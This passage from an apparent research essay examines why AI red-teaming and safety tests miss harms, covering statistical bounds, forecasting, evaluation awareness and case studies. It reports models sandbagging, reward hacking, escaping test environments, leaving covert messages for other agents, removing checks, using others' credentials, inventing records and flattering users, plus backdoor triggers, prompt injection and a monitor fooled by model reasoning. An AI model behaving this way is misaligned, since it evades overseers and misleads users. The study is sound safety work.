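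Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to adaptive searches by replacing the harm rate with the chance that a whole campaign succeeds. Suppose a red team would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because failure is nine times as likely against an acceptable model (0.9/0.1). A fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence if the worrying harm rate were 0.1 per cent.

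A more aggressive team isn't necessarily more informative. If it would break 90 per cent of unsafe models but also 85 per cent of acceptable ones, its failure to break a model reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur made up these percentages as an illustration. Real ones are hard to find, because estimating how often a team breaks unsafe models requires a positive control, a model that testers already know to be unsafe. The developer of the email assistant could keep an early version that leaks bank details, have several new teams attack it, and report how many succeed. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

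A red-teaming campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply. Treating the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's 2026 classifiers as independent trials would give a very low bound on the failure rate, with no clear meaning. The FAR.AI tests that found no failure don't count as an unsuccessful campaign, because the attacks didn't adapt.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

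A developer can learn more from a test that finds no failure by measuring how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model produces the harmful behaviour in a single response to that prompt. A prompt that the model refuses in every test may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour. The researchers extrapolate from the prompts with the highest probabilities to the larger number of prompts that the model will receive after release.

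An invented example shows the pattern they look for. Suppose that one prompt in 10 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, one in 100 has at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−2. The exponent halves each time the group of prompts becomes ten times smaller. If this continues, one prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10^−1, so the model will fail on it at least one time in ten. Testers could have forecast this from 1,000 prompts, even if none of those prompts had a probability that high.

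Jones and colleagues transform each probability *q* into a score, −ln(−ln *q*), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each one is. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not all.

In tests of requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all sample sizes, this fell to 72 per cent, and the average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts were very far off. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it understates the risk.

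Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate directly from the model, but a real attacker would accept any useful answer. In a smaller experiment closer to that situation, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. They correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half 75 per cent of the time.

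The method assumes that the prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. This was true in the misuse experiments because one program generated both sets. Real attackers, however, change their requests after a refusal and share what works. A jailbreak technique that appears a month after release may produce prompts far more dangerous than predicted from the test sample. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study adaptive attackers or changes in the distribution.

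The forecasts are also untested at the scale of real use. They covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but checking this would have been too expensive. Developers should therefore investigate a worrying forecast and be more suspicious of a reassuring one. Jones and colleagues also caution that the alternative, searching for the worst prompt, may find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss common ones if the search is misdirected.

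The assumption that future prompts resemble past ones is more plausible for ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They used these counts to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, and compared the forecasts with what happened. For GPT-5.4, changes in what users asked caused little of the largest errors. If the test environment had perfectly matched the real one, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

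The test environment didn't perfectly match real use, and the worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of a behaviour that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They were more accurate than that assumption for most of the kinds whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

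Before checking the results, Williams and colleagues also registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003 per cent or more. By the rule of three, this is the bound that 100,000 conversations without such behaviour would provide. Their wording is worth copying because the stated rate shows readers what the claim does not rule out, such as a behaviour that occurs almost 3,000 times in 100 million conversations.

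### Failure types seen only once

Testers who have found some types of failure will want to know how likely they are to see another. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this during their codebreaking work in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new type is

*N*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of observations and *N*₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once.

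Suppose testers run 1,000 sessions with the email assistant, and each session shows at most one type of failure. They see some types many times and 12 types exactly once. The estimated chance that the next session will show a new type is 12/1,000, or 1.2 per cent.

This works because the next session is in much the same position as one removed at random from the 1,000. The removed session's failure would be new to someone who had seen the other 999 only if its type occurred nowhere else, which is true of 12 sessions. The next session therefore has about a 12 in 1,000 chance of showing a new type of failure.

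The estimate is rough, since another 1,000 sessions could easily have produced 8 or 16 types that occurred exactly once. It also doesn't measure how many types remain or how bad they are. The 1.2 per cent could come from two fairly common failures that the testers happened to miss or from thousands of very rare ones. If no type occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, but there may still be failures left to find. A test that finds no failures always gives an estimate of zero, so the rule of three is more useful in that case.

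The way testers work can easily make the estimate wrong. The formula assumes that every session comes from the same process, but a red team usually moves on once it has found a failure. If the developer pays only for new types of failure, testers will report each type once, and the estimate will be much too high. If testers spend a week repeating their favourite attack, it may be much too low. The developer could avoid both problems by setting aside some sessions with fixed instructions and having testers report every failure, including duplicates.

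Even then, the estimate covers only failures that the same sampling could produce and the same judge could recognise. If all 1,000 sessions were in English, it doesn't cover failures in Welsh. If the judge checks only for fraud and privacy leaks, it records any other harm as "no failure", so that harm never adds to the 12. A low estimate can therefore mean that the testers have found nearly all the failures this method can detect.

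### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make this assumption false. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test will look safer than it is. This was one concern about OpenAI's training against covert actions.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a capability test. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic suggests that a model might underperform to avoid behaving dishonestly, to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. It also admits that its ways of measuring awareness are imperfect.

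Running more trials doesn't solve the problem of a model recognising tests. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of 10,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 2,000 can show how it behaves in use, so if no test finds a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate in use is 0.15 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. If it recognises every test, the result provides no upper bound on that rate.

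Tests can also make a model's behavior look worse than it is in real use. In a post on 3 December 2026, OpenAI reported that models with high rates of metagaming (reasoning about the test and what its designers want) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, because people usually expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested.

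*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models working as agents responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

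How a model interpreted the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Infobae reports that models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but 22.8 per cent of the time when they inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. That makes sense, because a model that mistakes a warning for an attacker's trick will conclude that it should ignore the warning.

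Those figures alone can't show that the guess caused the behaviour, since harder tasks might have led to both wrong guesses and failures. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment that varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong objective lowered the rate.

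The study is still a narrow basis for correcting other results, because it covered six models from one company and matched tests to real situations only approximately. Not every safety test makes models look worse than they are. In a test of fraud or deception, a model that correctly guesses the objective may behave better than it would in use, which would make it look too safe. According to OpenAI, models that did better in the warnings test also tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it misjudged their success rates.

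Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. When Williams and colleagues used real conversations as tests, the models showed signs of knowing they were being tested about as often as in production, and much less often than in traditional tests. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because a simulated tool may give an inconsistent reply that reveals the test. OpenAI warns that newer models are better at spotting such flaws, so they may recognize a test that earlier models did not.

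Reading a model's reasoning, as in the study of covert actions, reveals a suspicion of being tested only if the model writes it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, argue that researchers can still study the problem directly in current models. For sandbagging, some researchers have proposed training a model on the dangerous task to bring out its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply examples, such as known software flaws, but not for abilities that no human has. Even when the training reveals what the model can do, the developer still has to find out how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

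## Why red teams miss harms that nobody has named

A test that finds no failure can mislead because the model recognised the test, or because nobody was looking for the harm that occurred later. In the invented case of an assistant that answers relatives' messages for a year and leaves families quarrelling over promises they don't remember making, a well-funded red team would probably have missed the harm even if the model hid nothing. There are several reasons for this, and money helps with some much more than others.

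### Searching without a target

An adaptive search works because the tester can tell whether each attempt came closer than the last. Suppose an attack on the email assistant succeeds only if the tester gets six details right, such as the sender's name and the format of the message, and each has ten options. If the assistant's replies reveal when one detail is right, the tester can settle them one at a time in at most 60 attempts, but if he learns nothing until all six are right, he faces a million combinations. Most real attacks fall somewhere between these two cases.

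A tester who has never thought of family quarrels as a possible harm has no target to work toward, so he can't judge his progress by comparing a polite reply to an aunt with a polite reply to a cousin. He will probably turn to a harm where he can see progress, as testers in the early exercises did when they kept returning to whatever was easiest to produce.

More money buys more attempts, but undirected attempts are little better than random sampling. A developer could instead pay people to live with the product for a few weeks with no assignment. One of them may run into something odd, but it will count as a finding only if somebody recognises it as a harm.

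### Judges with a fixed list

A judge that checks only for listed harms passes any transcript whose harms are all unlisted, so testing more transcripts with it adds to the false reassurance about unlisted harms.

It is easy to ask human readers whether anything else in a transcript seemed strange, but harder to find someone who will read the answers and has the authority to act on them. An AI judge can be given the same open question, but the text written by the model it is judging may mislead it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of a 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on the real internet. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were a simulation, and the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of its actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The monitor was already checking for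 reckless behaviour, but it had treated the model's claim about its surroundings as true.

### Assumptions the whole team shares

Adding testers helps only if they think differently. If ten testers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of thinking of a certain harm, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will. If they all think alike, the chance stays at 20 per cent however many the developer hires.

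Red-teamers tend to resemble one another. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most red-teamers employed by developers know little about languages, culture, history, law or ethics, and that most tests are in English. They also cite the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Before the war, Israeli analysts agreed that Arab troop movements posed no threat. The analysts had seen the troops, so more observation of the same kind would not have corrected their mistake. Israel later set up a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side") to argue against the prevailing view.

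A developer that hires outsiders also has to let them question the plan. Majumdar and colleagues want them to do this before anyone builds the system, when a red team can still ask whether the problem needs AI and how users might rely too much on the system.

### Harms spread over months or across many people

Some harms, such as dependence, take longer to develop than a red team's test lasts. Others appear only across many users. Suppose an assistant advises ten million students on what to study, and recommends the same promising profession to most of them. Each student gets sensible advice, but the profession can't employ them all.

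Money can pay for a study with many people over many months, but it can't make the study finish sooner. Developers also change their models faster than such studies can finish. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. Researchers who finished a six-month study of one version would have to argue that the result still applied to the version people were using by then.

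### Tools and settings missing from the test

The same model can behave very differently depending on the instructions, software and other agents around it. OpenAI measured this after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in one hacking evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. A red team that tested only the finished product could therefore have missed a danger in the developer's laboratory.

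Money helps most with reproducing the real setting, because a developer can pay engineers to build a faithful copy. But the developer can't copy every setting. Ten optional tools give 1,024 possible combinations, and the language, the length of the task and the number of agents can vary too. The developer has to choose which combinations to test, and will tend to choose the ones it already worries about. After release, customers will also connect the model to tools that didn't exist during the test.

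### How to classify a missed harm

A harm that surprises a developer was either unnamed, untested or wrongly tested. It was unnamed if nobody had described it in terms a tester could use, untested if somebody had described it but nobody had tested for it before release, and wrongly tested if the developer ran a relevant test in conditions where the harm was unlikely to appear. Untested harms call for better priorities and wrongly tested ones for more realistic tests, but neither remedy helps much with unnamed harms.

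After an accident, people can search old writing and find a remark that now looks like a forecast, which makes it hard to judge whether anyone had named the harm beforehand. A fairer method counts only what people wrote before the accident, and only if a tester could have turned it into a success criterion.

The number of other warnings the developer had also matters. Suppose a developer has a list of 500 worries and enough money to test 50. If it picks them at random, each harm on the list has a 90 per cent chance of going untested. If an untested harm later occurs, a critic can truthfully say that the developer knew about it, but that criticism is fair only if the developer had reason to rank this worry above most of the others.

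### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

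Sycophancy had been named as a harm long before the GPT-4o update. Anthropic researchers published a study of it in several companies' assistants in 2023. OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. The experts who told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a concern for the whole industry spoke after the update, so their remarks can't count as a prediction.

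On this record, sycophancy had already been named as a harm, but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no test for it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users, and this harm could occur without any malicious intent.

OpenAI ran a trial with a small number of users, but it measured their approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. Sycophancy tends to increase approval, so a trial a hundred times as large would probably have led OpenAI to the same wrong conclusion with more confidence. The training had a similar weakness because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. According to The Decoder's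 summary of OpenAI's explanation, the company gave too much weight to immediate feedback and too little to what users prefer over time.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good results of the user trial. It released the update, and wrote a week later that this had been the wrong decision.

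OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had said the same about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell whether the company ignored a clear warning. If they felt uneasy about every second update, their unease was weak evidence of a problem, but if they had never said it before, the decision to launch looks much worse. Any developer that relies on expert impressions should keep a record of them, including concerns that proved unfounded, so that it can tell these situations apart.

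The case is also limited evidence about red-teaming, because OpenAI's account doesn't mention a red team for this update. OpenAI used them for its most advanced models and for risky new product features. A red team with the usual instructions to look for malicious use might not have helped. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the user trial looks good. The second promise matters more for harms nobody has anticipated, because it gives weight to concerns that fit no existing category.

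### Emotional reliance on chatbots

People worried about emotional attachment to chatbots decades before ChatGPT. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In its August 2024 safety report for GPT-4o, OpenAI discussed emotional reliance and called for further study. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The company had by then named emotional reliance as a risk and begun to study it, but it said this research was not yet part of its checks before release.

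*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, shows what such a test requires. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups for four weeks. Each group used one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) for one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). The researchers used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

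The researchers had to choose the study's four outcomes in advance, so they could measure only harms that somebody had already named. They also needed measurements from the start of the four weeks, because people who were lonely at the end may have been just as lonely at the beginning. And they had to study people in their everyday lives, because a tester playing the part of a user can't show whether real users see less of their friends.

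The number of hours was not the main difficulty, because red teams can spend as much time as the study did. Fang and colleagues asked participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, or about 2,300 hours in total, and outsiders spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype of Anthropic's classifiers. Even one full-time tester could talk to ChatGPT for 2,300 hours in a little over a year, but that would be a single person using it for a salary.

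Even this trial left open whether chatbots make people lonelier. People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led people to use it more. The differences between the randomly assigned groups were more mixed. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one. To find out, a developer would have to give some people no access or vary how much they could use it, and probably run the trial for longer than four weeks.

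The study came out in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released the sycophantic update. Its participants had talked to earlier versions of the model, so even a reassuring result would not have applied to the updated version.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code, without telling the user. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as philosophy or personal advice, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice that the user had not asked for. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

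The intention behind the code seems to have mattered. When the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, the training didn't produce the wider misbehaviour.

A red team testing the original GPT-4o couldn't have found this behaviour, because it didn't exist until somebody trained the model further. A team testing the altered model would have known it was meant for programming, so they would have checked its code, quickly found the security flaws, and perhaps stopped there. They might also have tested its refusals, since researchers already knew that further training could weaken them. But the altered model still refused many harmful requests that a jailbroken model would answer, so that test would have missed most of the problem. To find the rest, the team would have had to ask a programming assistant questions unrelated to code, such as what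 it wished for humanity.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. The hostile answers also appeared only with the trigger. Even a tester who asked the right questions would have found nothing wrong without knowing the trigger.

Betley and colleagues came across the effect while studying whether models can describe the behaviour they have learned. Before publishing, they took an unusual precaution against hindsight. They showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Those researchers found the real results very surprising, which is much better evidence that nobody had predicted the effect than a later memory of being surprised.

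This is the closest of the four cases to an unnamed harm, but it isn't a pure example, because dangerous advice and hostility were on every developer's list. Nobody had named the connection between those harms and a narrow set of flawed code. The researchers discovered a new route to known harms, one so far from the usual routes that nobody could have told from a list of harms where to look.

Once they had described the effect, other researchers could test for related ones on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) described a model that the company had deliberately trained on 80 sets of tasks whose flaws let a model cheat. In simulations the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. None of the public models that Anthropic put through the same cybersecurity simulations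 behaved as badly. A developer could plan an experiment around the original result about 18 months after it astonished researchers.

### Agents that reached real systems

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents reached real computers in 2026 while the companies were testing how well the models could hack. Escape from a test environment was already a named risk. OpenAI had built controls to keep the agents off the internet, and its technical report lists uncontrolled outbound network activity among the risks those controls were meant to address. The report also describes the agents' motive as familiar. They were looking for the answers to their tasks instead of solving them, which researchers call reward hacking.

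OpenAI says it had tested and validated the isolated environment, but the agents escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws in the supporting software. It also seems to have mattered that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks and that the agents rarely gave up. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the ones the agents discussed with one another. The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate, but they had found a way to leave messages in a shared software service, so that one could continue where another had stopped. A test with a single agent, a solvable task and a short time limit could easily have missed all this, and on the available record, OpenAI had tested for escape under the wrong conditions.

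The cooperation is harder to classify. OpenAI's technical report calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Researchers had already warned about collusion between AI agents, but mostly too generally for a tester to know what to build. The improvised message board is more fairly described as a new route to a known harm than as a specific prediction that OpenAI had overlooked.

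OpenAI also had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but it did not run this safeguard on these evaluations. OpenAI explains that it had concentrated on training runs and internal use of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. Anthropic had made a similar choice. It had used its models to look for weaknesses in its own test environments since it developed Mythos Preview, but it says "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside companies. Both companies had treated a safety test mainly as a way of measuring danger, and had paid less attention to the danger of running it. A red team that shared this view would have had no reason to attack the test itself.

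OpenAI reports that the monitoring system it used in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but by August OpenAI knew what to look for and had improved its monitors with the incident in mind. The monitors it could have switched on in early July might therefore have performed worse.

People at OpenAI did see warning signs. In late May, one team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led responders to the same evaluation, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. As with the testers' unease about GPT-4o, it would help to know how many similar alerts proved harmless. The outside organisations METR and Redwood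 Research investigated the incident, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. As a result, the explanation for why the earlier warnings went no further comes mainly from OpenAI.

In Anthropic's case the models didn't have to break out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, although the instructions told Claude it had no internet access. In July Anthropic considered these events closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. By September it had changed its mind, and thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. It had described milder forms of both tendencies in earlier safety reports, and did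 not consider them a new kind of misbehaviour.

Anthropic says its testing before release did not anticipate the incidents. Here too, the risk had already been named but was tested under the wrong conditions. Anthropic had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world.

Anthropic then built such an exercise, entirely in simulation, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of its runs. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. At Mythos 5's rate, a tester would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing the problem within two runs, so Anthropic needed a different situation much more than a larger test. But the 82 per cent figure makes the problem look easier to find than it was in the spring, because the people who designed the exercise already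 knew what had gone wrong, and the program that ran it tried to provoke misbehaviour. The models that thought they were in a simulation were also correct this time.

Even when searching for past incidents, Anthropic at first looked only at runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In July it reviewed 141,006 such runs and found three incidents. In August it came across another group of runs that also had access, one of which contained a fourth incident from January. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

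Anthropic had also faced a choice much like OpenAI's in 2025. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks that taught the model to respect boundaries. The version without these tasks did slightly worse in behaviour tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers removing those tasks a mistake. In this case, at least, the company has published enough to show that the warning from the tests was weak at the time.

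### The reply that somebody had predicted it

A sceptic can use these cases to argue that unnamed harms are a distraction. People had described sycophancy, emotional reliance and escape from a test environment years before they caused trouble, and the insecure-code experiment produced hostile answers of a familiar kind. On this view, developers already have plenty of predictions, and they need someone whose job is to turn those predictions into tests more than they need more imagination.

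The sceptic is largely right about these four cases. OpenAI was adding sycophancy tests within days of withdrawing the update, so expense is unlikely to have been the obstacle. A developer should check the harms people have already raised before it pays anyone to look for new ones. It can list the harms that its staff, its critics and the research literature have described, and record whether a test exists for each, when someone last ran it, and whether the model had the same tools, time and company as in real use. That last check would have been the important one for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

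But the sceptic concedes that a red team usually tests what the plan contains, under the conditions it sets. If the team misses well-known harms because nobody put them in the plan, there is even less reason to expect it to catch harms that nobody has thought of. The sceptic has shown that developers could prevent many surprises by other means, but has not shown that red-teaming would have found them.

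Prediction is also harder than the argument implies. A tester given the prediction "an AI system might escape" still has to think of combining an unsolvable task, an open connection and instructions that deny the connection exists. Testers have to work out such details for each item on the list, and until a harm occurs they often have little evidence of which items deserve the effort.

Finally, these four cases came to light because somebody was able to notice them. Millions of people saw the flattery within days, and the agents left detailed logs. Researchers already had questionnaires for loneliness, and Betley's team happened to ask a programming model an odd question. A harm that nobody notices won't appear in a collection of cases like this one. The share of known surprises that somebody had predicted is therefore weak evidence of how many unpredicted ones remain.

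## How to look for harms that nobody has named

An ordinary red team can judge its progress against a success criterion, but a search for unnamed harms has none. Developers can still improve their chances of finding such harms by letting people and programs explore the system freely and by monitoring it in use. Both methods require someone to take strange results seriously before knowing what they mean.

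### Letting people explore

Suppose the developer of the email assistant hires ten people to explore it for 40 hours each, including a nurse, a divorce lawyer, a translator and a retired debt collector. The developer asks them to use the assistant for their own work and write down anything that surprises or bothers them. The report form has fields for what happened and what the tester expected. It has no field for the type of harm, because a tester who has to choose a type may leave out an observation that doesn't fit any of them.

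Four hundred people using the assistant for one hour each would put in as much time as the original ten using it for 40 hours each, but only the ten could come across a problem that takes 20 hours to develop. If a problem occurs once in 200 hours of use, the ten have an 86 per cent chance of encountering it. If people notice it only one time in four, the chance that anyone reports it falls to 39 per cent.

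Mixed expertise helps people see why an oddity matters. In 2025 a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team first thought that an attacker couldn't use the flaws. It then combined its expertise in computer security and AI agents to develop an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites.

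Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with what could go wrong for people where the product will be used, then working back to how it might happen. They point out that benchmarks measure harms people have already thought of, so when a model can do something its predecessors couldn't, the team tries to work out what harm might follow and builds new tests for it.

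Persuasion was one such ability. The team thought newer models might be more persuasive than existing chatbots and considered how a criminal could use that. It built a demonstration in which a model could carry out a scam in a spoken conversation. This showed that automated scams were possible, but not how many people would fall for one. Fraud was already a known harm, so the team had found a new way to commit it.

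Microsoft came closer to defining a new harm when it tested how AI responds to users in distress. Testers played people who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or said they intended to harm themselves. There is no attacker in these conversations, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that testers ask themselves questions such as "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?" Microsoft is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour and rank the possible harms by severity. Testers who feel uneasy about an output could use these guidelines to make a judgement that others can check.

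Bullwinkel and colleagues write that red-teaming "can discover novel categories of harm", but none of their five case studies is a clear example. The cases cover scams, distress, illegal content, gender stereotypes in generated pictures and a well-known type of software flaw. They suggest that a red team can turn a vague worry into a test, but they give less evidence that it can find a harm nobody had worried about.

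Public exercises can bring in people a company wouldn't think to hire. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes three exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held with public bodies in late 2024. The first, a pilot with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. But the organisers had already chosen the failures to look for, such as a meal planner giving harmful advice or a film guide revealing spoilers. They picked the testers for the second exercise from the 30 highest scorers in the first, and this method favours people who are good at assigned tasks.

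In the second exercise, testers had to attack the products and also assess the list of risks they were working from, which gave them a chance to point out what it left out. Other organisers should copy this. In the third, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, testers looked for bias across nine countries and languages, which produced data for new benchmarks. Local testers may recognise an insult that no developer has listed. The public plausibly finds harms that companies miss, but the paper doesn't compare the two groups' findings.

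### Letting programs explore

A program can try far more situations than ten people can. OpenAI's adversarial auditors have considerable computing power and can change both a model's task and its environment. They have caught models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

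A failure rate found this way isn't the rate in ordinary use, as with the calendar invitations that made the email assistant leak bank details. If a model invents missing records in 60 per cent of runs where a file disappears halfway through, OpenAI would still have to count how many real tasks lose a file that way to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

The findings are also closer to new instances of known harms than to new kinds of harm. OpenAI already had fixed evaluations for circumventing restrictions, misleading users and taking improper actions. The circumstances can still be surprising, since someone writing tests for escape might imagine a model trying to avoid control, but not one trying to get its work back. When an audit reveals a gap in the fixed evaluations, OpenAI confirms the finding and builds a new evaluation from it. It also checks whether its safeguards would detect and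 contain the failures.

OpenAI's GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, has a narrower purpose. It mainly practises prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the target will read. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes how GPT-Red learned by repeatedly attacking models that were learning to defend themselves. OpenAI says that GPT-Red did better than human red-teamers when OpenAI reran a 2025 experiment, and that it found a type of attack the researchers hadn't seen before. That attack was a new way to cause a known harm, since the aim was still to make a model follow somebody else's instructions.

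Researchers in an OpenAI competition separately found a very similar attack around the same time. OpenAI claims that GPT-Red found it first, but later acknowledged the group's work in its paper. The overlap between independent searches can help estimate how many attacks neither has found. If two searches find 20 and 15 types of attack, with 3 in common, the total is roughly 20 × 15 / 3, or 100. They have found 32 between them, so about 68 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both searches are likely to find the easiest attacks first. It also leaves out anything that neither search could have identified as an attack.

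GPT-Red is weaker at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation or use images. OpenAI therefore still employs human red-teamers and sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack they have found so that it can look for variations. This division of work is sensible, but it doesn't solve the problem of unnamed harms, because OpenAI had to define a successful attack in advance to train GPT-Red. The model wasn't trained to report a polite and accurate reply that would damage a family over a year.

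### A search for a planted objective

It is hard to tell how good auditors are at finding hidden problems when nobody knows what the problems are. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) therefore planted one. They trained a model to seek the approval of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even when those programs were wrong. They first trained it on invented documents about the programs' mistakes, such as a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of these mistakes, and it then also exploited others that appeared only in the documents.

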